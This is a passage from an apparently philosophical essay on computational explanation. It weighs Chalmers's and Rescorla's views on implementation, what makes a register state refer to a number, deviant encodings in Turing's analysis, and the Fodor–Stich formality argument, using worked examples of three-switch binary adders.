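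Chalmers concedes several points to Rescorla. As a pluralist, he thinks different kinds of explanation answer different needs, and he regards explanations by content as reasonably good on their own. He also grants that register programs have more claim to be mechanistic than Bayesian models do. The addition program lists storage places, operations and their order, while the formula for the width of the block gives only a result. A brain could reach 54.8 by multiplying and dividing, by pooling the activity of two groups of neurons, or by looking up an answer it had learned.

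The abstract of a philosophy talk, *Bayesian Perception*, contains a similar warning. Most Bayesian models in perceptual psychology describe what an optimal observer would do, and researchers use them as benchmarks. When people perform almost as well as the benchmark, that alone does not show that the model also describes the algorithm in their heads, though it is tempting to presume so.

Chalmers answers that the comparison with digestion fails because digestion depends on its materials in a way that cognition does not. In his original paper, he grants that every instance of digestion implements some computation. But his SPARC workstation could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. He claims that a system is cognitive, by contrast, because of the computation it implements. If so, it makes sense to look for the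 causal topology of a mind, even though nobody does this for a stomach.

This reply is only as strong as the claim about cognition, which Chalmers acknowledges is controversial. The corresponding claim about addition is easier to accept. We can replace an adder's switches with wooden levers or water valves and still have an adder, whereas a stomach made of levers would not digest food. But the replacement parts must still stand for numbers, and the causal topology does not obviously guarantee that they will.

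### Where a recipe stops

Recipes for machines end in operations that they leave unexplained, just as a cookbook may say to chop an onion without explaining how to hold the knife. Rapaport, a computer scientist, quotes Bozşahin's argument that computers "cannot be syntactic machines all the way down". At some point a machine must do something without a further rule for doing it. The addition program stops at "add one", and the combinatorial-state automaton stops at "middle changes if right is Q". To show that only the automaton is a recipe, Chalmers needs to explain why its stopping point is better.

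One possible reason is that "add one" conceals a procedure, since in binary it involves carrying. But a formal transition can conceal just as much. Take the addition program and replace its numbers with arbitrary labels. The machine now has a component for each register, with the values N0 to N7, and a component for the current instruction, with the values A, B and C. One of its rules is:

```
if the instruction is A and register 2 is N3,
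register 2 becomes N2 and the instruction becomes B
```

This is a combinatorial-state automaton, and it mentions no numbers, but it leaves out the notation as completely as the original program did. Its registers could be two eight-position dials or two rows of three switches. An engineer faces the same design problem whether she has to build a part that goes from N3 to N4 or a part that adds one. The labels may even make the job harder, because she has to read eight separate transitions instead of the rule "add one, and go from seven to zero." The rule would also help her design a register with a fourth switch, while the list of transitions ends at N7.

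The rules for left, middle and right are a better recipe than the rules for N0 to N7 because they divide the register into smaller parts. Both sets of rules omit content, so that omission cannot explain why one is better. Chalmers prefers combinatorial-state automata to finite-state automata because they capture causal organization in finer detail. How much detail they capture depends on the choice of components, and a modeller can choose large ones. A computational description in Chalmers's sense therefore need not be a full mechanistic description, which fixes the notation, algorithm and architecture.

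A more promising reason is that the builder needs a way to know when she has finished. Under the formal rules, her machine only needs states that cause one another in the right order, and she can test for this by watching it. The instruction "Add one to the number in register 1" also requires the states to refer to numbers. Chalmers asks for an account of when a system represents the number two, and the program doesn't provide one.

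How much this matters depends on what reference requires. Cummins holds that an adding machine's states represent numbers because the machine's operation matches addition. If so, a builder who gets the transitions right has nothing more to do, and "add one" is as good an instruction as its formal counterpart. If reference also depends on something outside the machine, such as how people use it, then the builder needs more than the correct transitions to carry out "add one", and the program does not explain how to get it. But in that case, following the formal instruction does not guarantee a machine that refers to numbers either.

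So the recipe standard counts strongly against Bayesian models, which usually omit the steps altogether. It counts only weakly against register programs because, although a program over numbers is an incomplete recipe, so are many programs over formal states.

### Implementation as accurate description

On Rescorla's own theory of implementation, *descriptivism*, a machine implements a model exactly when the model is a true description of it, as with the addition program. The states in the model can be of any kind, including states with content, so "register 1 refers to two" is as acceptable as "switch 2 is on".

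Rescorla agrees with Chalmers that the causal structure of the system must mirror the formal structure of the model, but he denies that this is enough. In his example, an architect asks an engineer for an elevator that follows a table. The elevator has four buttons (open, close, up and down) and four states, one for each combination of door (open or closed) and floor (first or second). The engineer builds a booth that cannot move. It has the same buttons and a working door, but a red light, on or off, replaces the two floors. When the architect presses "up", the light goes out. The engineer, who has studied theories like Chalmers's, explains that the booth has exactly the causal structure in her table, but she fires him.

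The example also bears on the recipe standard. If the engineer had received only the formal pattern, with labels for the states, he would have followed the recipe correctly and still delivered a useless booth, so a usable recipe for an elevator has to mention floors. Rescorla compares computational models to cookbook recipes, saying that a process implements a recipe when the recipe accurately describes it, which includes adding salt where the recipe calls for it. Chalmers's recipes are sufficient only for features that stay the same when everything except the causal pattern changes.

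An opponent could say that registers are different because floors are part of the elevator's surroundings. Rescorla therefore describes two adding and dividing machines, R10 and R13, that are physically identical inside. R10's users write numbers in base ten, and R13's users write them in base thirteen. Each machine follows Euclid's method, starting with "115" and "20" in its registers, and puts "15" in a third.

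For the users of R10, the result "15" is correct, because 115 divided by 20 leaves 15. In base thirteen, "115" and "20" stand for 187 and 26, and "15" stands for 18. But 187 divided by 26 leaves 5, so R13 has not found the remainder. If the machines continue, both end with "5". Five is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, but the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. Rescorla concludes that R10 implements the program and R13 doesn't, although their causal structures are the same.

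Chalmers could reply that the program is about numerals rather than numbers. On this view, "add 1" is shorthand for an instruction to replace each decimal numeral with the next one, and both machines follow the instructions equally well. Rescorla objects that this would change what computer scientists mean, because their instruction doesn't specify a notation. He accepts that philosophers may sometimes have good reason to revise a science, but he thinks they would need an excellent argument here.

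The case of R10 and R13 supports Chalmers on one point and Rescorla on another. It supports Chalmers because we can predict that "15" will appear in the third register without knowing which base the users have in mind, and an explanation that works for both machines should not mention the base. It supports Rescorla because we have to say what the numerals stand for to explain why R10 can be relied on for a problem about remainders and R13 cannot.

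Rescorla allows that formal descriptions are often true of the same machines. He discusses a vending machine that takes five- and ten-cent coins and has three internal states, and grants for the sake of argument that these states are nothing more than their roles in the machine's table. If a drink costs fifteen cents, the three states keep track of whether the customer has paid nothing, five cents or ten cents. An engineer might well say that one of them refers to five cents. On Rescorla's theory, whether this content belongs to the model depends on how people use the model to describe machines. He denies that this makes implementation subjective. The meaning of "add salt" also depends on a linguistic practice, but given that practice, whether the cook added salt is a matter of fact.

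Descriptivism establishes that "register 1 refers to two" can be part of a true computational description. But a true description may not explain anything, since a model could also accurately describe the colour of the machine's case. Rescorla holds that a computational model in psychology is a hypothesis, and that scientists explain aspects of a creature's mental activity by finding a model that describes it correctly. Chalmers can accept Rescorla's view and still ask for the recipe.

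### Less mechanism than Chalmers asks for, and more

Egan thinks that a description can explain a capacity without giving a recipe or referring to the outside world. A *function-theoretic* explanation identifies the mathematical function that a device computes, such as addition. In Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing computes a function that smooths the light intensities across the image and picks out where they change sharply. Mathematicians understood both functions before anyone applied them to a cash register or an eye, so someone who learns that a mechanism computes one of them can use what is already known about the function to understand the mechanism.

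Suppose an engineer has a sealed box and a long record of its inputs and outputs. Once she realizes that the box adds, she can predict outputs for inputs not in the record. She can also see that the order of the inputs won't matter and that adding zero will change nothing. But she can't learn from the theory of addition whether the box runs a loop or works column by column.

Other philosophers would say that she now knows precisely what needs explaining but has not begun to explain it. Bechtel and Shagrir report this as a common view of Marr's top level. They contrast it with Egan's position and with that of Piccinini and Craver, who regard descriptions at the top two levels as incomplete sketches of mechanisms. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* defends the importance of stating what needs explaining. A good statement is usually mathematical, and making one requires attention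 to the demands the environment places on the mechanism. This takes work in the case of the cash register, because one has to know about shoppers and bills to see that the machine should add.

Egan and Rescorla both see explanatory value in descriptions above the level of mechanism. Rescorla includes the width of the block in the explanation of a perceptual judgement, but Egan holds that the mathematical function provides the explanation and that everyday contents, such as widths and edges, are a gloss on it. This difference is hard to see in an adder because the content of its registers is itself mathematical.

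Marcin Miłkowski, another participant in the exchange, thinks Chalmers asks for too little mechanism. He warns against confusing a formal model of computation with an account of how a physical system implements it. The definition of a Turing machine, for instance, doesn't specify how long a step takes. Miłkowski thinks a proper explanation also has to cover the physical system that carries out the steps.

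The rules for left, middle and right illustrate Miłkowski's complaint. Under these rules, the left switch changes in a single step if the other two are on. In a real circuit, a signal takes time to reach the left switch. If a builder follows the rules exactly but sets the clock too fast, the next tick will come before the signal arrives, and her machine will miscount. The rules don't specify how fast the clock can run, so by his standard even this automaton is an incomplete recipe.

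Chalmers can answer that his definition requires the transitions to be reliable, so the hurried machine does not implement the automaton. This is a fair defence of his theory of implementation, but it helps him less with explanation, because requiring the parts to work reliably doesn't tell anyone how to make them do so. His automaton leaves the builder to choose the signal's speed, just as Rescorla's program leaves her to choose the notation.

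### What it does, why it is right and how it does it

Much of the disagreement arises because people want to know different things when they ask for an explanation. Someone who asks what a circuit does may be satisfied with "it adds", which refers to numbers. The details of the mechanism would not answer that question as well. An engineer with a complete list of the circuit's gates may still wonder what the circuit is for, just as the archaeologist can watch the wheels of her device turn without seeing any sums.

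Someone else may ask why the answer is right. In the addition program, each pass leaves the total of the two numbers unchanged, and the machine stops when register 2 is at zero. The whole total is then in register 1, so register 1 must refer to the sum. This proof is complete, and it holds for any notation in which the basic operations do what they are supposed to.

The same proof does not work for the rules stated in terms of N0 to N7 until someone adds that N2 stands for two, N3 for three and so on. Without that addition, the machine can follow or break its rules, but it cannot get a sum right or wrong. An explanation of correctness therefore needs reference, but it also needs the order of the operations, which the proof uses. The statement "Register 1 refers to two, register 2 refers to three, and the result refers to five" reports a correct answer without explaining it.

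For a machine that adds in columns, the proof also has to include some of the mechanism. A 1 in each column is worth twice as much as a 1 in the column to its right, and the proof relies on this to show that the machine can replace two 1s in one column with a single 1 in the column to its left. Explaining why this machine's answer is right therefore requires saying how it writes its numbers.

Chalmers is asking how the machine does it. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini says that a semantic description tells us what a system's function is, and that mechanistic explanation begins when we ask how the system fulfils it. He counts the intermediate steps as part of the mechanistic explanation. But the addition program describes intermediate steps in terms of the numbers they involve, so it is partly semantic and partly mechanistic. It explains how the machine adds,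 given that it can add one, subtract one and test for zero, but not how it does any of those things.

The same distinction applies to the Bayesian example. Someone judged the block to be 54.8 millimetres wide because it looked 54 millimetres wide and felt 58, and she had reason to trust her eyes more. Rescorla is right that this is an explanation of her judgement. But it explains little about how her brain combined the two estimates, and Chalmers is right that it would not help anyone to build a brain.

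An explanation of correctness has to assume something about what the registers refer to, which an explanation of the mechanism can avoid. The proof about the addition program shows that the answer is right only if the registers refer to the numbers in question. An engineer could inspect every switch and wire in R10 and R13 without finding out whether "15" refers to fifteen or eighteen.

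## What makes a state refer to the number two

The definition of an abstract machine doesn't specify which states of a real machine, if any, represent two, so Chalmers asks for a separate account of this.

An account of what makes a state refer to something might, in many cases, start from causes. The height of the mercury in a thermometer can stand for the temperature because the temperature makes it rise and fall. But the number two doesn't cause anything. The philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith observes in his manuscript *Computational Reflections* that no physical barrier can block a reference relation. A machine calculating the digits of π would still be calculating them in a lead vault or on Alpha Centauri.

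Philosophers of mathematics face a similar problem, because people seem to know about numbers without ever having been affected by one. In *Semantics and the Ontology of Number*, Snyder describes two responses. One is that people can know what an arithmetical statement expresses without any causal link to numbers. The other is that a numeral such as "17" may not be a referring term.

A causal account could instead appeal to collections of things. If a turnstile advances a register each time someone passes, the setting 010 regularly follows the passage of two people. But this links 010 to two people, or to two turns of the turnstile, and the account needs a further step to link it to the number two. A register that only receives the results of other registers' calculations lacks even this link to a collection.

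### One circuit, two readings

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a circuit that counts up into one that counts down. The swap changes an adder in a less obvious way. For example, one circuit adds two three-switch numerals and drops the last carry, so it adds *modulo 8*, starting again from zero after seven. If an engineer sets one register to off, on, off and the other to off, on, on, the result is on, off, on.

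| Reading | First register | Second register | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off is 0, on is 1 | 010, two | 011, three | 101, five |
| Off is 1, on is 0 | 101, five | 100, four | 010, two |

On the first reading, the circuit has added two and three. On the second, it has taken five and four and produced two, which is 5 + 4 + 1 modulo 8. The same formula fits every other pair of inputs. A setting that stood for *n* now stands for 7 − *n*. If the old inputs were *a* and *b*, the new ones are *x* = 7 − *a* and *y* = 7 − *b*, and the new result is

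```
7 − (a + b)  =  x + y − 7  =  x + y + 1   (modulo 8)
```

The extra one comes from the carry line into the right-hand column. No column sits to the right of it to send a carry, so the line is always off, which means 1 under the new labels. The rule for adding each column still holds after the swap. For example, two 1s and a 0 give 0 with 1 to carry, and if we swap every digit, two 0s and a 1 give 1 with 0 to carry, which is also correct. Someone who had always used the second reading would see a normal binary adder with a permanent carry into its first column.

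The switches give no reason to prefer either reading. Electronic engineers use both conventions, and they call it *negative logic* when the lower voltage stands for 1. We can sometimes also choose how to group voltages into vehicles, as in Shagrir's example of a gate with three voltage ranges.

### A mapping that preserves structure

On Cummins's view, the states of an adding machine represent numbers because the machine's operation matches addition under some interpretation. This rules out the second reading if we insist that the circuit is an adder, since *x* + *y* + 1 is not addition. But other readings pass the test. Let each setting stand for three times its usual number, modulo 8:

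| Setting | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tripled reading | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The circuit still takes 010 and 011 to 101, which now means that six plus one is seven. It adds modulo 8 under this reading for every pair of inputs, because tripling two numbers and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then tripling the sum. Although 010 refers to two under the usual reading and six under this one, the circuit is equally accurate under both. It gives the true sum for 36 of the 64 possible pairs and overflows for the rest.

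This particular problem arises because a real register has room for only finitely many numerals. If an adder had exactly one numeral for every natural number, only the usual reading would match addition. Only one numeral would produce all the others above zero by repeated addition, so that numeral would have to stand for one.

Cummins knew that his account had to restrict which interpretations count. He points out in *Interpretational Semantics* that if any one-to-one pairing of two functions' cases counted as an interpretation, every adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. To read the machine as multiplying, a user would have to ignore the display and do the multiplication herself, because the display is "4" after both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, while the products of the inputs are four and three. Requiring the interpretation to preserve structure excludes multiplication, but Cummins thinks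 this is still too weak, because 2π(*x* + *y*) has the same structure as *x* + *y* and a simple adding machine doesn't compute it.

Cummins concludes that an interpretation has to be *direct*, meaning roughly that the machine must do the calculating, not the person reading it. He admits that he can't define directness. Forbidding the reader to calculate would exclude too much, because people who grew up with decimals may find reading a base-three display as hard as doing a sum. A reader could also evade the ban by using a table that lists every answer in advance. Cummins imagines another bad interpretation that is just like the usual one except that "5" stands for Richard Nixon, and again he has no general rule to exclude it. He assumes that a suitable notion of directness exists because the standard explanation of adding machines is correct and depends on one. That may be reasonable for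 someone who already accepts the explanation, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the tripled reading is direct.

His other defence is to accept that a state has many contents. A machine represents numbers only relative to the function that it simulates, and a machine that simulates one function always simulates many others. "Register 1 refers to two" is then short for "register 1 stands for two on the reading that makes this circuit an ordinary adder". An engineer can work with that, but there is no further fact about what the register refers to, so reference cannot explain why the circuit is an adder. Having so many readings is also a practical problem for researchers who look for numbers in neural networks, and some of them therefore limit the mappings they will accept.

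### Causal role

Cummins regards his theory as essentially equivalent to a *functional-role* theory, on which a state gets its content from what it does in relation to other states. The state for two is the one that gives the state for five when the machine adds it to the state for three, that comes after the state for one when the machine counts, and so on. Chalmers is sympathetic to this view for numbers, and remarks that the right causal structure may nearly suffice for mathematical content. Most of what there is to know about two is its relations to other numbers, so a state with matching relations plausibly refers to it, but this reasoning does not extend to a state that supposedly refers to Paris.

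On this view, adding operations to a machine can rule out more readings of its registers. Suppose the adder's registers are also connected to a circuit that adds one and to a lamp that lights at zero. The tripled reading no longer fits, because under it the new circuit adds three. Only one of the 40,320 possible pairings of settings with numbers makes it true both that the circuit adds one and that the lamp lights at zero. In that pairing, the setting that lights the lamp is zero, the setting the circuit produces from it is one, and the rest follow in order.

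But "adds one" and "lights at zero" already describe the circuits in terms of numbers. If we swap the labels, the same two circuits subtract one and light at seven. Some description of the operations will fit any pairing of settings with numbers. The causal structure determines a single reading only after someone has said which operations on numbers the circuits perform. A defender of causal role could add that the best reading is the one with the simplest operations. This works well against the tripled and Nixon readings, but less well against the swapped labels, since subtracting one is about as simple as adding one.

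Rescorla's machines R10 and R13 are also a problem, because they have the same internal causal structure but, in his view, their numerals stand for different numbers. Chalmers's qualifier "nearly" allows something outside the machine to determine which number a numeral stands for in such cases.

### Function and history

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks for an account of content that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. He calls the question of what determines a representation's content the "content question", and says the answer must depend somehow on how inputs produce the representation, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. His theory combines functions with *exploitable relations*. A system has a *task function* when it reliably produces some outcome and natural selection, learning or the system's own survival helps to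 explain why it does. The exploitable relations are correlations or structural correspondences between the system's internal states and things in the world. On this theory, a state represents what it does because one of these relations explains how the system performs its task.

Suppose a three-switch register controls how many coins a change machine pays out, and the machine was adjusted in response to customer feedback until it gave the right change. When the register is at 010, two coins come out. That correlation explains why customers get the right change, and so why the feedback led to no further adjustments. Pairing 010 with six explains nothing about the machine's success, which rules out the reading that triples every number.

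The swapped reading, on which 010 refers to five, is harder to rule out. If the tray always starts with seven coins, 010 correlates both with two coins paid out and with five left behind. Shea could answer that the customers' feedback concerned the coins they received. But the machine never pays out two coins without keeping five, so that feedback may not determine whether 010 refers to two or five.

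Cummins makes a general objection of this kind to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who also use function to choose between interpretations. He argues that selection acts on a physical structure, which is the same whichever of two matching contents we assign to it. A robot that "thinks" it is simulating a function of numbers would pick up rubbish as well as one that "thinks" it is simulating its surroundings, if the two have the same form. The objection is strongest where the alternative contents always occur together, as with the coins. Where they don't, Shea can appeal to the difference in how well they explain success. Even then, he has explained only how a state can stand for two coins, and would still need to explain how it comes to stand for the number two.

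Theories that depend on history face a different difficulty, which philosophers usually illustrate with *Swampman*, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by accident. An adder that formed by accident would have no designer, customers or past. If reference requires a history, none of its states would refer to two when it produced its first sum, even though it would work exactly like an adder from a factory.

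For a manufactured adder, the relevant history includes the designer's intention, which determines which reading is correct when several fit the circuit equally well. But an intention can fail. Cummins gives the example of a programmer who says that a data structure represents an opponent's hand at bridge. If the program plays hopelessly, he thinks she should say only that she meant the structure to represent the hand. Similarly, a designer can't make 010 refer to two by intention alone if the circuit does nothing suitable with it.

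### The people who use the machine

Smith holds that we have to interpret a pattern of bits as meaning something before we can say that a machine computes a sum. He applies this even to the difference between a program and its data. If a computer's memory has two halves, changing either half while keeping the other fixed changes the machine's behaviour. Smith considers it an interpretation from outside to call one half the program and the other half the data.

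Programmers routinely choose whether to treat the eight settings of a three-switch register as the numbers from zero to seven or to let the settings that begin with 1 stand for negative numbers, so that 110 is minus two instead of six. The same adding circuit works for both. Given 110 and 011, it produces 001, which is the correct answer to −2 + 3 if the programmer is using negative numbers, and otherwise the result of 6 + 3 overflowing. Nobody could tell which interpretation was right by examining the circuit, though the rest of the program might make it obvious.

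An interpretation that comes from outside a system need not be arbitrary. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that a physical system implements a computation only relative to a *labelling scheme*, a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. It also argues that there can be good grounds for using one scheme over another. For a calculator, these might include the marks on its keys and how its owners use the results.

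The view that convention determines reference faces a problem when the convention conflicts with how the machine works. In Cummins's calculator with crossed display wires, "5" appears whenever the sum is eight. If the users' convention determines what the display refers to, it refers to five and the answer is wrong. If the machine's operation determines this, the display refers to eight and the answer is right, though nobody can read it. The two descriptions differ over whether the fault is in the arithmetic or in the labels, but on both the calculator is defective because its display wires are crossed.

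More seriously, convention needs people whose thoughts already have content. Shea accepts that a word such as "cat" plausibly gets its meaning from what its users take it to mean, but points out that thoughts can't get their meaning in the same way without an endless regress. So convention may explain why a calculator's register refers to two, but not how anyone can think about two. And if nobody chose a notation for some internal state, as in a trained neural network, no convention determines what that state refers to.

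In an ordinary adder, the circuit's behaviour and human convention can together determine what a register refers to. The behaviour rules out interpretations under which the circuit doesn't add, and its makers and users choose among the rest. The claim "register 1 refers to two" is then either true or false, but its truth depends partly on their choice, which is a fact outside the machine.

### Kripke's argument about machines

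Even if everyone agrees that 010 stands for two, it may be unclear which function the machine computes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke defined a function called *quus*, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers fit quus as well as plus. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

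Kripke argues that we can doubt even what an adding machine does, so comparing her to one doesn't remove the doubt about her. A machine with two 32-switch registers can't take in a number above about 4.3 billion. Even if its result register is large enough for every sum, everything it could ever do is compatible with both plus and a version of quus that differs from plus only for inputs above that limit. The machine's program doesn't help, because it consists of symbols that someone could also interpret in a deviant way.

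An adder with a cut carry line gives 1 for 2 + 3. We would call it a broken adder, but it also correctly computes some other function, one whose value for 2 and 3 is 1. Kripke argues that the machine's physical makeup doesn't determine which description is correct, because what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. A designer could even have wanted the wires to melt or the gears to slip.

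Chalmers can reply that his definition of implementation depends on a system's actual dispositions and does not use the idea of malfunction. The intact and damaged adders implement different automata, whatever anyone intended. Each automaton has a fixed list of states, so there is no rule about oversized numbers for the machine to follow or break.

Chalmers's definition settles which formal computation the machine carries out, but it includes neither numbers nor standards of correctness. It therefore can't settle whether the intact machine computes plus or quus, or whether the damaged one has made a mistake. Shea's task functions would give a standard of correctness for the damaged machine, since people kept machines of this type for the sums they produced. But nobody kept a machine for sums too large for it to produce, so its history doesn't favour plus over quus either.

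One could object that the column rule has no special clause for numbers above 4.3 billion. An engineer could add more columns of the same type to the registers, and the larger machine would still give sums. This is a good reason to prefer "it adds" as a description. Kripke answers such appeals to simplicity by saying that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but can't create the fact.

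This argument gives little reason to doubt that register 1 refers to two. Plus and quus take the same numbers as inputs, so 010 can stand for two whichever function the machine computes. The swapped and tripled readings are a more direct challenge to the claim that register 1 refers to two.

### Notations that contain the answer

A strange enough reading can make a trivial machine seem sophisticated. Let the settings 100, 101, 110 and 111 stand for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and let the four settings with the left switch off stand for 0, 1, 4 and 6. If we run a wire from the left switch to a lamp, the wire and lamp become a prime detector, because the lamp lights only when the number is prime.

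Whoever wrote this notation first had to sort the numbers into primes and non-primes. With infinitely many numbers, sorting them may be impossible. Rescorla uses the same trick in his notation for a set X, which lets a machine decide whether a number belongs to X by checking whether a row has an even number of strokes. X contains the code numbers of all the sentences provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. If the axioms are consistent, no Turing machine using ordinary numerals can decide which numbers belong to X.

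*Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several related ways to make a Turing machine solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing machines supposedly can't do this, but in each case the encoding of the input or output makes it possible. Smith likewise says that the halting problem becomes trivial if we remove all constraints on how machine states represent numbers.

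Rescorla notes that with this trick, every function from numbers to numbers is computable in some notation, if the notation for outputs may differ from the notation for inputs. If the two must be the same, this still holds for every function that has only finitely many different values. The opposite policy, calling a function computable only if a machine can compute it in *every* notation, excludes even "add one". Shapiro proved that the only functions computable in every notation are those that differ in at most finitely many places from a constant function or from the function that returns its input unchanged.

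So an account of which functions of numbers are computable has to exclude some notations. Rescorla argues that Alan Turing's 1936 analysis doesn't exclude them. Turing imagined a clerk who calculates with symbols on squared paper. The clerk can recognize only finitely many arrangements of symbols at a glance, has only finitely many relevant states of mind, can change only the symbols under observation, and can move attention only a limited distance at each step. These limits concern the symbols, not the numbers they stand for, so a clerk who used the notation for X could respect them all.

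### The charge of circularity

The obvious repair is to require a notation in which people can work out which number any numeral stands for by following a step-by-step procedure. The notation for X fails this test. Rescorla endorses the requirement and uses it to complete the argument that Turing machines with ordinary numerals can compute every computable function of numbers. But he thinks that with this requirement, Turing's work fails as a *definition* of computing with numbers. The definition would be circular, because it would explain computing one number from another by using the idea of computing a number from a symbol.

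Rescorla considers several solutions. One is to settle on a single notation, such as rows of strokes. This gives the right list of computable functions, but the Babylonians calculated in base sixty, and he sees no reason why a definition of computing should mention strokes and leave out Babylonian numerals. Another is to accept any notation that we can mechanically translate into strokes. He objects that a translation is useful only if we can read the result, so nobody would accept a notation because it translates easily into one we can't read.

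Shapiro proposed a more attractive condition: a machine must be able to get from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next. People need this ability for counting, and the condition mentions only operations on symbols. Rescorla grants that it comes much closer, but gives a counterexample in which a number can have more than one numeral. It uses infinitely many ladders of numbers. Each ladder starts at a different member of a set whose membership no machine can decide, and goes up by one at every rung. Each rung gets a numeral, in a fixed order that covers all the ladders. From any numeral, a machine can easily find the numeral for the next rung of the same ladder, so it can add one. But it has no general method for working out which number a ladder starts from, so it can't work out in general which numbers its numerals stand for.

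If every number has exactly one numeral, as Shapiro assumed, his condition and Rescorla's accept the same notations. The remaining dispute is over which condition explains why those notations are suitable. Rescorla thinks adding one is possible because the notation is readable. Shapiro worried that "determining what number a numeral denotes" was too vague to use, because it suggests knowing a number without any notation.

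Copeland and Proudfoot agree that a definition must exclude deviant encodings. In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), they defend Turing's analysis against the charge that this makes it circular, and they discuss a principle about notation that they call Turing's Notational Thesis. The first line of Turing's paper, which Smith quotes, gives some support for a defence. Turing introduces the computable numbers there as those "whose expressions as a decimal are calculable by finite means", so he specified a kind of notation from the start. Rescorla would object that this is another case of choosing one notation among many. He replied to Copeland and Proudfoot in 2012, and according to the abstract on PhilPeople, their solution doesn't succeed and a genuine conceptual analysis is still to come.

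The circularity does no harm to the mathematics, because all the notations that people actually use give the same computable functions. It matters more to someone who hopes to explain reference to numbers entirely in terms of operations on symbols. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, take up Kripke's remark that computation is closely tied to knowing *which* number one has found. Someone who runs Euclid's method on 115 and 20 and gets "5" knows which number is the greatest common divisor, but someone who gets a row of strokes in the notation for X may have no way to find out which number it stands for.

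For a three-switch register, the readability requirement doesn't rule out any reading, even one that makes a wire count as a prime detector. Cummins's rough idea of directness is more useful here, because the person who wrote that notation, rather than the circuit, worked out which numbers are prime.

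## Whether reference does explanatory work or only labels the mechanism

Suppose the people who make and use the three-switch register have agreed that 010 refers to two. An engineer who has traced every wire of the adder can predict what it will do with 010 without knowing this. "Register 1 refers to two" might therefore be only a convenient way of saying that the register's three switches are set to 010.

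### The formality argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor published an early version of this thought in 1980, and Stephen Stich drew a more radical conclusion from it in 1983. Applied to the adder, the argument goes like this:

1. The adder responds only to the physical form of its numerals. A gate receives a current or it doesn't, and nothing else about the register reaches it.
2. Two registers in the same setting therefore get the same treatment, even if they refer to different numbers. For example, 110 and 011 give 001 whether a programmer reads 110 as six or as minus two.
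3. So a difference in reference makes no difference to what the adder does, as long as the setting stays the same.
4. Whatever makes no difference to what the adder does is not one of the causes of what it does. Reference drops out of the causal story.

In this debate, *formal* or *syntactic* properties are those a machine can respond to without regard to meaning, such as the shape of a symbol or the position of a switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to nineteenth-century logic. Gottlob Frege stated rules of inference that depend only on the form of sentences, and well-chosen rules of this kind lead from true premises only to true conclusions. The column rule likewise depends only on 0s and 1s, but it leads from the numerals for two and three to the numeral for five.

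Fodor set aside reference but wanted to keep content. People's thoughts tend to follow one another in ways that make sense given their meaning, and he thought a machine with well-chosen formal rules shows how a physical thing could do this without any new kind of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, his early discussion also suggests that symbols of the same formal type share a *narrow* content, which does not depend on the outside world.

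Stich wanted psychologists to give up content altogether. Dietrich's *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989) sets out two of Stich's reasons. One is that we attribute beliefs to other people by judging how similar they are to us. The results depend on who is judging, and the method breaks down for very young children or people who have had strokes. This objection doesn't apply to an adder, because we don't work out what its registers refer to by judging how similar it is to us.

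Stich's other reason does apply to adders. He holds that psychologists should ignore any difference between two people that does not show up in their current, internal, physical states. If someone had made an exact copy of Dietrich yesterday, only the original would have the right causal connection to his great-grandmother. Their thoughts would therefore differ in reference, but the two men would behave the same way, so Stich thinks psychology has no use for the difference. An engineer could say the same about a factory-made adder and an exact duplicate that formed by accident.

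However, the four steps concern causes, and reference might explain something without being a cause. The philosopher Tyler Burge points out that other sciences classify things by their relations to things outside them. An organ is a heart, roughly, if its function is to pump blood. Physiologists explain a good deal by calling an organ a heart, even though the muscle contracts because of what happens in its cells.

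Fodor's own position raises a different worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a car's shadow. The shadow moves along the road in a regular pattern, but its position now does not cause its position a second later. Similarly, when the addition loop takes register 1 from two to three and then to four, the switches may produce each number in turn without one number causing the next.

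### Changing what a state refers to

One way to find out whether something is a cause is to change it and see what happens. If someone moves the car's shadow by moving a street lamp, the car will not swerve. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2014), Rescorla bases his reply to the formality argument on this idea, using the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* theory. On this theory, a factor is causally relevant to an outcome if changing the factor is a way of changing the outcome.

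Heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so temperature is causally relevant to pressure, and we can say so without describing the molecules. Rescorla gives a psychological example in the 3:16 AM interview. In Bayesian models of vision, the visual system starts with the assumption that slow movement is more probable than fast movement. Changing this assumption changes how fast things seem to move, so it is causally relevant, although the models do not describe the neurons involved. Rescorla also doubts that adding mechanism always improves an explanation. The gears of the presses that print banknotes are in some sense part of what produces inflation, but describing them does not improve an explanation of inflation.

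Rescorla comes to different conclusions about computers and people. An ordinary computer has *derived intentionality*, meaning that its states refer to things because people interpret them that way. If the adder's users agreed that 010 stands for five, the reference of 010 would change, but the adder would work as before. He concludes that reference is causally irrelevant in such a machine. He therefore agrees with Fodor and Stich about the three-switch register, but leaves open whether a really sophisticated robot would be different.

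A person has *original intentionality*, because her own mental life and her dealings with the world help to determine what her thoughts are about. Changing the content of her mental representations can change what she does. For example, if someone manipulates her into wanting orange juice instead of water, she will go to the refrigerator instead of the sink.

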